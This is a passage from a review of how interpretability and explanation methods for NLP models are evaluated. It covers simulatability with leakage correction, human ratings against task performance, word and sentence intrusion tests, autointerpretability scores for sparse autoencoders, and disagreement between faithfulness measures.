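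The score requires three predictions of the model's output for each text: from the text alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if the prediction from the explanation alone is right. The researchers put leaking and non-leaking explanations in separate groups and calculate, within each group, how much the explanation improves on the text alone:

gain = accuracy with text and explanation − accuracy with text only

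LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

The two gains count equally, however many explanations each group contains. In this invented example, two models each explain their ratings of 100 film reviews:

| | Reviews | Right from text only | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, leaking | 90 | 54 | 90 | +40 points |
| Model A, non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |
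| Model B, leaking | 50 | 30 | 45 | +30 points |
| Model B, non-leaking | 50 | 30 | 40 | +20 points |

Model B's explanations have the higher LAS, (30 + 20)/2 = 25, compared with (40 − 10)/2 = 15 for model A's. With explanations, people predict more of A's ratings (95, compared with 85 of B's), but A's explanations help only when they give away the rating.

The correction had a similar effect on real data. For a set of commonsense questions, one model's explanations led to correct predictions 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for explanations written by people, but the model's explanations had an LAS of −1.3, compared with 14.7 for the human ones. Hase and colleagues used a language model to make the predictions. Three of them also made predictions for 600 items, and their results agreed moderately with the language model's on which explanations leaked (a correlation of 0.53) but less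 on which ones helped (0.29).

Leakage is not a fault in itself, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time for the commonsense questions and 97% for the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. But with rates this high, a few odd explanations can change the score considerably, because if 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half of the result.

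### Why ratings are weaker evidence than performance

Asking people to rate an explanation takes much less effort than testing what they can do with it. But participants cannot see the model's reasons, so they have to judge an explanation by how it reads and whether it seems to support the answer. Their ratings may measure plausibility instead of usefulness.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data. For income records, they averaged 5.10 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Ratings of single explanations did not predict success either. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but a researcher could not use the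 ratings to pick the more helpful method.

In the leakage study, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that gave away the answer. On a five-point scale, these explanations averaged 2.58 against 2.44 for the others on the commonsense questions, and 3.21 against 3.02 on the sentence pairs. A developer who selected explanations by rating would therefore tend to favour those that give away the answer. The ratings also did not correlate well with LAS.

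### Explanations in real decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, warn against relying on simplified tasks or ratings. The alternative is application-grounded evaluation, in which people do the real task.

Such a study can still mislead if the model is better at the task than the participants. Anything that makes people agree with the model will then improve their decisions, even an explanation with no useful content. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that earlier studies had found benefits only in this situation. They ran experiments on three data sets with a model about as accurate as the participants. People made better decisions with the model's help, but adding explanations did not improve their decisions further and made them more likely to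 accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found a similar problem in fact-checking. Its 80 crowdworkers checked claims with either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those with explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but they still did not do significantly better than those using the search engine.

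*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results from a test with professional social media moderators. Structured explanations reduced the time per decision by 7.4%. Generic ones made no difference, and moderators often ignored them. Lay participants have less reason to ignore an explanation, so studies without professionals could miss this.

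### Studies of current language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and predicted its answer to a related question, first without the explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

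Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model. The evidence is thin, because accuracy did not improve on two of the seven kinds of related question, and there were only 100 questions of each kind. The rise in confidence is much clearer, but little of it was justified. The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing detail that turned out not to matter to the model.

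Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. There were 25 participants in each of five groups:

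| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

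Palod and colleagues call both the reasoning text and the one-sided argument persuasive but not informative, but their figures do not support this for the reasoning text. It increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and it led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments, which the researchers recommend. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, even the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that no explanation made people good at this task, since the best groups were right only about 60% of the time.

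The study also found that ratings diverged from performance. Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning text. Yet a different model wrote the argument afterwards, while DeepSeek-R1 itself produced the reasoning text on the way to the answer. When participants called the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 66.7% judged correctly when they called it unhelpful.

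Palod and colleagues cite a similar finding from an earlier study, published by Kim and others in 2025. Explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

Online studies now also have to make sure participants don't consult another AI system. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) had people check and correct a model's answers, warned them when they copied text from the task, and excluded 36 who did so at least twice.

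### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 on explainable AI. They filtered these for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" and read the 253 that remained. They found that 128 papers, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations with people.

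The true share is probably higher, because the filter covered only titles and abstracts and did not search for "user study", one of the most common names for such a test. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier review by Nauta and others, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included a test with users. The two figures are for different sets of papers, and neither is specific to NLP, but both imply that most papers include no test with people.

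Some of the 128 studies provide little evidence. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants only whether they found the method explainable or preferred it to an obviously worse one. Better studies are scarce partly because controlled studies with people are hard to run on a large scale. For the same reason, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers have begun to use language models as the participants in simulation tests.

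## Replacing human judges with formulas and language models

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, compared 16 rotated versions of word embeddings, each with 300 dimensions. Asking human judges even one word intrusion question per dimension would have required 4,800 questions, so they used a formula instead. Later researchers have used language models. A formula or model provides evidence about people only if it succeeds and fails on the same explanations as people do.

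### The distance ratio

Park and colleagues took the top five words of each dimension and added an intruder in the usual way, but nobody had to find it. Instead, they calculated how far the intruder was from the top words, relative to how far the top words were from each other:

DR = (1/d) × Σ D_inter(a) / D_intra(a)

The sum runs over the d dimensions. D_inter(a) is the average distance between the intruder and the top words of dimension a, and D_intra(a) is the average distance between pairs of those top words. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The best rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for skip-gram embeddings, a version of word2vec, and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe.

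Madsen and colleagues object that distance is directly related to how the researchers chose the words. The top words all have high values on the dimension, and the intruder has a low one. Cosine similarity adds up the products of two words' values on each dimension, so a shared high value brings the top words closer together, whatever they mean.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. It uses the list "handsome, feel, unpredictable", which has no obvious theme, with "drama" as the intruder. Each top word has the value t on the first dimension and 1 on a dimension of its own:

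| Word | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | Dim. 4 | Dim. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| handsome | t | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| feel | t | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| unpredictable | t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| drama (intruder) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine between any two top words is t²/(t² + 1), so their distance is 1/(t² + 1). The intruder is at distance 1 from all of them. For the first dimension, the ratio is therefore

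D_inter / D_intra = t² + 1

It is 2 when t is 1 and 10 when t is 3. People would find the intruder equally often in both cases, because they would see the same four words.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each usually contributes much less to the cosine. Words with similar vectors also tend to have related meanings, so closeness is some evidence of a theme. But the results of Park and colleagues fit the objection. For six of their eight kinds of rotation, a dimension's ratio correlated with the size of its top words' values at 0.84 to 0.89. They conclude that larger values make a dimension more interpretable, but the arithmetic would produce a correlation like this even if the words had nothing in common.

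The rotation probably did help. In a random sample of dimensions, the original skip-gram embeddings had lists like "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", while the rotated ones had lists like "pennsylvania, ohio, maryland, philadelphia, illinois". The ratio is less trustworthy for comparing different kinds of embedding. The sparse vectors from the 2015 method scored lower than the original embeddings, at 1.089 against 1.258 for skip-gram. For word2vec, however, Subramanian and colleagues' human judges found the intruder more often with the sparse vectors than with the originals. The two studies trained their embeddings differently, so this comparison is not a direct test of the formula.

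### Coherence scores for topics

Researchers who study topic models usually measure how related words are by counting how often they occur together in a collection of texts. According to *Evaluating Topic Quality with Posterior Variability* (2019), one early score added up the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair of top words, and a later one used a normalised version (NPMI):

PMI(v, w) = log [p(v, w) / (p(v) p(w))]

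NPMI(v, w) = PMI(v, w) / (−log p(v, w))

Here p(w) is the probability that a text contains the word w, and p(v, w) is the probability that it contains both v and w. NPMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose that "suspense" and "drama" each occur in 1% of film reviews and that 0.4% of reviews contain both. If the words were independent, 0.01% of reviews would contain both, so PMI is log 40, or about 3.7, and NPMI is about 0.67.

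Common words share many texts because they are frequent. PMI accounts for this by dividing by the words' separate probabilities. This matters for topics made of common words, such as one that began "world, one, like, good, even", which people rated only 1.0. The scores also don't use the model's own vectors, but they are still partly circular if the counts come from the topic model's training texts, because a topic model groups words that occur together.

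*Machine Reading Tea Leaves* (Lau, Newman and Baldwin, 2014) compared automatic methods, including a program that learned to find the intruder, with human judges. It treated evaluating single topics and evaluating whole models as separate tasks. A method can evaluate whole models well but single topics badly, because its errors on single topics may cancel out in a model's average.

A formula that agrees with human judges on older topic models may not agree with them on newer ones. Hoyle and colleagues point out that researchers had developed coherence scores for classical models and then used them to rank neural models without repeating the human tests. When Hoyle and colleagues ran those tests, one model had the best coherence scores, but the human judges did not favor any model. A difference that people do not notice is not evidence that one model's topics are more useful to them, even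 if the formulas detect real differences that are too small for a human study to find.

### Language models that look for the intruder

A language model can answer the same intrusion questions as people. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* tried this with GPT-3.5 and, on fewer examples, with GPT-4. The human annotators answered 1,024 questions for each kind of embedding, one for each end of its 512 dimensions.

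| Judge | Intruder found: original word2vec | Intruder found: independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 51% |

All the judges did better with the independent components, but the gap was 11 points for people and about 25 for GPT-4. These percentages are not fully comparable because the models were scored differently. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so the researchers asked the models each question five times, with the intruder in a different position each time, and required at least three correct answers. A model that always picked the third word would fail every question, and one that guessed at random would pass about 6% of them, whereas a person who guesses is right 20% of the time.

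The questions also differed, because people got the four most extreme words while GPT-3.5 got four drawn at random from the top 20. The study compares totals and does not report whether people and GPT-3.5 succeeded on the same dimensions. It is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5's results can predict which kind of embedding people will find clearer, but weak evidence about any single dimension.

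*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* reports a closer comparison, using sentences instead of words. A latent often responds to several neighbouring tokens or only in a certain context, so a list of single words could hide what it responds to. The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, and prepared each question as follows:

1. Divide the texts that activate a latent into ten groups by how strongly they activate it, and pick one group.
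2. Take four passages of 32 tokens from that group and highlight the tokens on which the latent is active.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other latents but not this one, and highlight about as many of its tokens at random.
4. Ask a judge which of the five passages does not belong.

Two of the researchers were the human judges. They tested 56 latents with about 10 to 20 questions each and found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 78% for the passages that activated a latent most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

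Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions about each latent. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ones, close to the correlation of 0.87 between the two people's scores on a smaller set of 40 latents. On that set, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The choice of model mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of intruders. Claude usually scored latents lower than the people did, which the researchers take as a sign that it was not relying on patterns too complicated for people to see.

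The human judges had designed the test and knew how latents behave, so their 65% may overestimate how well other people would do. The random highlighting may also have helped both the people and the language models. If the highlights fall on nouns in four passages and on "the" in the fifth, a judge can find the intruder without noticing a theme. People and language models could agree closely because both use this cue.

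The same study tried a much cheaper judge, a 22-million-parameter model that turns each passage into a vector. The score is based on whether a new activating passage q is closer to other activating passages, e⁺, than to non-activating ones, e⁻:

Δ = (1/N) × [Σ cos(q, e⁺) − Σ cos(q, e⁻)]

A similar formula covers new non-activating passages. This approach resembles the distance ratio, but the distances come from a separate model, so Madsen and colleagues' objection does not apply. The correlation with human scores was still only 0.48. The researchers suspect that the small model responded to a passage's general topic and responded little to the highlighted tokens.

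### How autointerpretability scores work

Most SAE studies score a description of the latent instead. After one language model has written the description, another uses it to predict the latent's activity on further texts. This is forward simulation with a language model in place of the participant. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the judge predicts how active the latent is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity.
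- In detection, the judge sees a whole passage and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some tokens have marks around them, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Take the latent that GPT-3.5 Turbo described as "phrases related to admiration or approval". In a fuzzing test with the film review, the judge should answer "yes" if the marks are around "best" and "no" if they are around "year". OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023, but it needs a strong model and a lot of computation, so many later studies use detection or fuzzing. One way to score them is balanced accuracy:

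BA = ½ × (share of activating examples accepted + share of other examples rejected)

A judge who always answers "yes" gets 0.5, the same as one who guesses.

A low score can be due to the latent, the description or the judge. A high score is easier to interpret only if the judge cannot predict well without a good description.

### High scores without the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. Each example is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating examples, the pipeline had cropped the text so that the latent's strongest activation was on the ninth token. That token is nearly always marked in activating examples and almost never in the others. Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced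 accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same examples.

Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version of the code had produced the originals. A wrong guess would change where the marks fall in non-activating examples. If those positions were random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the judges on only 523 of 1,001 test runs, which could easily be chance. A second rule scored 0.969 and avoids this uncertainty because it uses only the number of marks, which was usually higher in non-activating examples.

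These results show a fault in the test examples, but not that the language models exploited it. Chen looked for examples in which the ninth-token rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three judges. Each judge was right on 14 or 15 of its 16, so the judges rarely followed this cue. Sixteen is a small sample, however. The judges also tended to do better on latents for which counting marks worked better, and Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

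A simple control is to give the judge the description of a different latent. Chen did this with simulation tests on passages cut at random places, where the best guess based on position alone scored only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.194 and 0.019, so both models were clearly using the descriptions.

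Jev gave higher scores on Neuronpedia's passages, averaging 0.478, but ranked the latents similarly on both sets (rank correlation 0.732). The published rankings may therefore be sound even if the scores are too high. However, 49 latents and one judge are too few to rule out smaller errors in the ranking.

OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. For each neuron, they list the five most strongly activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which did not see the order of the passages. Chen recommends publishing every score next to the result of the best rule that does not use the explanation.

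### Scores for untrained models

A judge can use a description properly and still give a high score to a latent that reveals nothing about what the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the original and random models and computed fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE.

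The original and random versions often scored similarly, especially for the largest models. Among the smaller models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave the original model a new random vector every time a token occurred, which removed all connection between its activity and the text. Scores then fell nearly to chance, so the fuzzing test can detect when there is nothing to describe.

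A random network receives the same tokens as a trained one and responds to each consistently, so a latent may be active only on the word "film". The description "the word 'film'" is then correct and easy to understand, and its high score is justified. But the score doesn't show that training taught the model a concept.

Heap and colleagues found that another measure, token entropy, separates the two cases better:

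H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on token i, measured on the texts that activate it most. H is 0 if all the activity is on one token and log 4, or about 1.39, if four tokens share it equally. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy is only an indirect measure of abstraction, since a latent that responds to unrelated tokens also scores high. The researchers claim only that average autointerpretability scores cannot establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

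Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction for rebuilding the model's activation. One version kept the decoder directions close to their random starting points. Its latents scored 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same type. The researchers conclude that the score cannot confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

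That conclusion is too strong for this comparison. "Close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction r, which allows any direction of the form

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so a latent can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned from the data. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was not restricted at all, and the detection test depends on when a latent is active. Most of what the test measures was therefore still learned.

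Another of their versions is a better check because it fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained just the thresholds and the decoder. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so autointerpretability scores do distinguish an ordinary SAE from one whose latents respond to random directions, although a notable number of the random ones still scored well.

### Whether high scores predict usefulness

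A latent with an accurate description may fail to activate on many texts that fit the description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, asked it for ten similar ones and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents with autointerpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

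The usual tests can miss this because of how researchers choose the examples. The positive examples come from texts that activate the latent, and the negative ones are mostly random texts. If the "admiration" latent doesn't activate on praise for restaurants, such praise will never be a positive example and will seldom appear among the random ones. A developer who used the latent to find all the praise in a data set would miss part of it despite the high score.

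Tian and colleagues also checked whether the new passages were similar to the originals by having human annotators rate passages without knowing where they came from. The annotators judged 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most of the failures are therefore unlikely to be due to bad imitations. The problem affected only about 6% of high-scoring latents, but the researchers had already excluded most of the 10,000 latents they sampled, including rare ones and those that needed a longer context.

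Latents can also be useful for steering, in which a developer adds a latent's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their autointerpretability scores with their steering scores. For steering, a language model rated whether the output expressed the intended concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F), each from 0 to 2. The score is the harmonic mean:

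steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An output rated 2, 2 and 1 gets a steering score of 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the score 0. Kendall's τ between the autointerpretability and steering scores was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the SAE with the higher autointerpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions steer best, and when the researchers kept only those, the relationship disappeared.

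The descriptions can still be accurate despite the weak relationship. They are based on the texts that activate a latent, so they explain what it responds to, while steering depends on the latent's effect on the output. The study also used another language model to measure usefulness, so it does not show whether people would find the steered outputs better.

### When a replacement counts as human-grounded evidence

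Madsen and colleagues call it unfortunate that researchers so often replace people with simulated users, and they expect the results to be too optimistic. It is hard to know what is informative to people, and a simulated user may lack the limits that make explanations fail. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants could not remember the examples they had studied, but a language model's prompt can hold all of them. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, many people did not know the words in a topic about warships. A language model would probably handle those words correctly, so testing with one would hide the problem.

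The case for simulated users is mainly practical. One of the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained has 73,728 latents, so asking ten intrusion questions about each would require 737,280 answers. Few papers on explanations include any test with people, and without simulated users, many would realistically have no user test. Language models are also easy to rerun on the same questions when a method changes. Madsen and colleagues themselves would accept an "oracle model" as the judge in word intrusion. This is consistent with their objection if the oracle answers as people would, but researchers have to show that it does.

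To show that a formula or language model can replace human judges, researchers need to give both the same questions and compare their answers explanation by explanation. The people should resemble the intended users, and the natural standard is for the replacement to agree with them as well as they agree with each other. The sentence intrusion study did most of this, but its human judges were its own researchers. Hase and colleagues' simulated users, by contrast, agreed only weakly with people about which explanations helped.

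A language model's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still be much too high. Suppose people find the intruder for three latents 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a language model does so 80%, 90% and 100% of the time. The correlation is perfect, so the model can rank the latents, but it overstates how well people understand each one by 40 percentage points. Researchers who want to report how understandable an explanation is, and not just whether it is better than another, must also compare the model's scores with people's directly.

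A formula or language model that replaces human judges should also do much worse when given the wrong explanation, and it should beat rules that use no explanation. Otherwise its agreement with people may come from a cue in the examples. The comparison with people has to be repeated for new kinds of explanation, as the history of coherence scores shows. Without such checks, a language model's score is a functionally-grounded measure in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, because no people took part. It can still show that a description predicts when a latent is active, which is useful even if nobody has tested whether the description helps a person.

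## How changed measures make results hard to compare

Researchers have replaced the human judges in the word intrusion test and have also varied the number of words, the choice of intruder and the way they turn answers into a score. Madsen and colleagues find no consensus on how to measure interpretability in general. They cite research on attention, where different measures led to conflicting findings.

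If every paper adapts a measure to its own needs, readers cannot tell whether a higher score comes from a better explanation or an easier test. A larger change may even stop the test from measuring what it was designed to measure. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection to word intrusion tests done without people.

### Versions of the word intrusion test

| Study | What the judge sees | Right by guessing | Judge | How answers become a score |
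|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, topics | Five top words and an intruder | 1 in 6 | Eight crowdworkers | Share of judges who are right |
| Subramanian and colleagues, embeddings | Four top words and an intruder | 1 in 5 | Three crowdworkers | Majority answer, or a random one if all three differ |
| Prouteau and colleagues, French embeddings | Three top words and an intruder | 1 in 4 | 19 students | Share of answers of each kind, including hesitation |
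| *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* | Four of the top 20 words and an intruder, five times over | About 1 in 17 | GPT-3.5 | Pass if at least three of five answers are right |
| *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* | Four passages and an intruder passage | 1 in 5 | Two researchers, or a language model | Share of intruders found |
| Park and colleagues, rotated embeddings | Five top words and an intruder | None | A formula | Ratio of distances |

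The guessing rate is the easiest difference to correct:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose judges recognise the theme in half of the lists and guess in the rest. They will find 58% of the intruders in lists of six words, 60% in lists of five and 62.5% in lists of four, but the score adjusted for guessing is 50% each time. The adjustment does not correct for other differences between the lists. A shorter list could make the test harder, because three words give judges less evidence of a theme than five do, or easier, because a model's top three words may fit together better than its top five.

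Majority voting also changes the scores. Suppose each of three judges independently has a 60% chance of finding the intruder among five words, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other four. The average score is 60% by Chang and colleagues' method and 72% by Subramanian and colleagues' method, because two correct judges outvote a mistaken one. Voting can also lower a score. If each judge has a 40% chance and all the mistakes fall on one tempting word, as with "taxis", the majority is right only 35% of the time.

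The scoring method can change the results even when the data stay the same. SPINE scores 36%, 56% or 72% with the French students, depending on how the method treats hesitation. It scores one percentage point higher than SINr-NR under the first method and lower under the other two, although gaps this small could be due to chance.

Researchers also choose intruders by different rules. Subramanian and colleagues, for example, used a word's rank on the dimensions, while the study of philosophy journals matched the intruder's frequency to that of the top words. These rules mainly affect how hard the test is, since a rare or unrelated word is easier to spot. But they can also affect some models more than others, as may have happened to CTM, whose topics are closely related.

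Other changes affect what the test measures. Park and colleagues' ratio measures distances between vectors and doesn't require anyone to understand the words. *Word Equations* gave some judges the dimension's label as a hint, so their success depended partly on how informative the label was. Drawing words from the top 20 instead of taking the top four tests whether a theme extends further down the list, and using passages tests what a latent responds to in context. Differences in difficulty matter less if a study uses the same version of the test for all its models, but that doesn't help when the new version measures something else.

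### When two deletion scores disagree

For faithfulness, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking even if everyone computes the scores correctly. Take a text of three words, a, b and c, and a classifier that gives its predicted label these invented probabilities:

| Words left in the text | Probability |
|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.91 |
| a | 0.90 |
| b | 0.80 |
| b and c | 0.85 |
| a and c | 0.70 |

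One explanation highlights a and another highlights b. Their deletion scores are

sufficiency: 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01 for a, and 0.91 − 0.80 = 0.11 for b

comprehensiveness: 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06 for a, and 0.91 − 0.70 = 0.21 for b

The word a is the better explanation by sufficiency, where a low score is good, but b is better by comprehensiveness, where a high score is good. The word a is almost enough for the prediction by itself, but the classifier does fairly well without it. Removing b hurts the prediction more, because c lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70 when a is the only other word, and b offsets this.

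A developer who merges the two scores still has to choose how much weight to give each. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives b the higher score, 0.10 to 0.05, but counting sufficiency twice puts a ahead, 0.04 to −0.01.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen without a word like c. In their example, adding a feature never lowers the model's score, which is 20 for the full input of four features. They compare three attributions for the same prediction:

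| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity compares each feature's score with the drop in the model's output when only that feature is removed, and averages the squared differences. The two deletion scores use each attribution's top two features. A different attribution does best on each measure. The first attribution predicts the effect of each single removal perfectly, but it comes last on both deletion scores. Removing both feature 3 and feature 4 lowers the output by 19 points, but removing only feature 3 lowers it by 2 and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 1, because the model can still use the one that remains.

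### What an explanation claims

To find out where such measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them in a common form:

Faith(e; x, s) = A[ℓ(ω; s)], with ω drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for its prediction. The first component, ν, determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The second, ℓ, determines which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The third, A, combines the results. Five of the eight measures look like this:

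| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in the explanation's favour | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Only the highlighted words | The score stays high | Only one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the highlighted words | The score falls | Only one comparison |
| AOPC | Inputs that lack more and more of the top features | The score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs with small or large changes, as the researcher specifies | The attribution predicts the change in score | Average |
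| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | The score falls most for sets with a high total attribution | Correlation |

In this form, AOPC differs from comprehensiveness only in the altered inputs it uses. Retraining tests such as ROAR do not fit this form because they change the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation has to be accurate, but people can only judge its accuracy if it makes a definite claim, and a highlighted word doesn't make one. Highlighting a word could mean that the word is enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on it. An attribution can be read in even more ways, as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features by importance, or just a selection of the top few.

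Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ even when researchers compute both exactly. This is unlike a disagreement between two thermometers, which occurs because at least one is inaccurate and which better instruments would resolve. It is also unlike many disagreements about fairness, in which people have rival ideas of what fairness is.

It is less certain that no rival ideas of faithfulness are involved. Only measures based on the model's outputs fit the common form, so it is unsurprising that all eight share a behavioural standard. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to match the reasoning process, which is a different standard. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that a rival standard is possible and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

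### Disagreement about written explanations

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* counts how often two measures of faithfulness disagree on real explanations. Four language models explained their answers in a few sentences, and the researchers scored each explanation with both measures.

The first measure averages three tests. One checks whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model wrote about it. Another rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's prediction changes. The last removes important words from the input and checks whether the model detects that information is missing. The second measure uses only one test, which also edits the explanation to support a different answer. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model then switches to that answer.

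On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the two measures produced opposite results for 48.3% of explanations on average. The rate ranged from 35.8% for Mistral-7B to 54.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, and the average over all six data sets was 50.4%. For comparison, two unrelated yes-or-no labels differ half the time if at least one is "yes" half the time.

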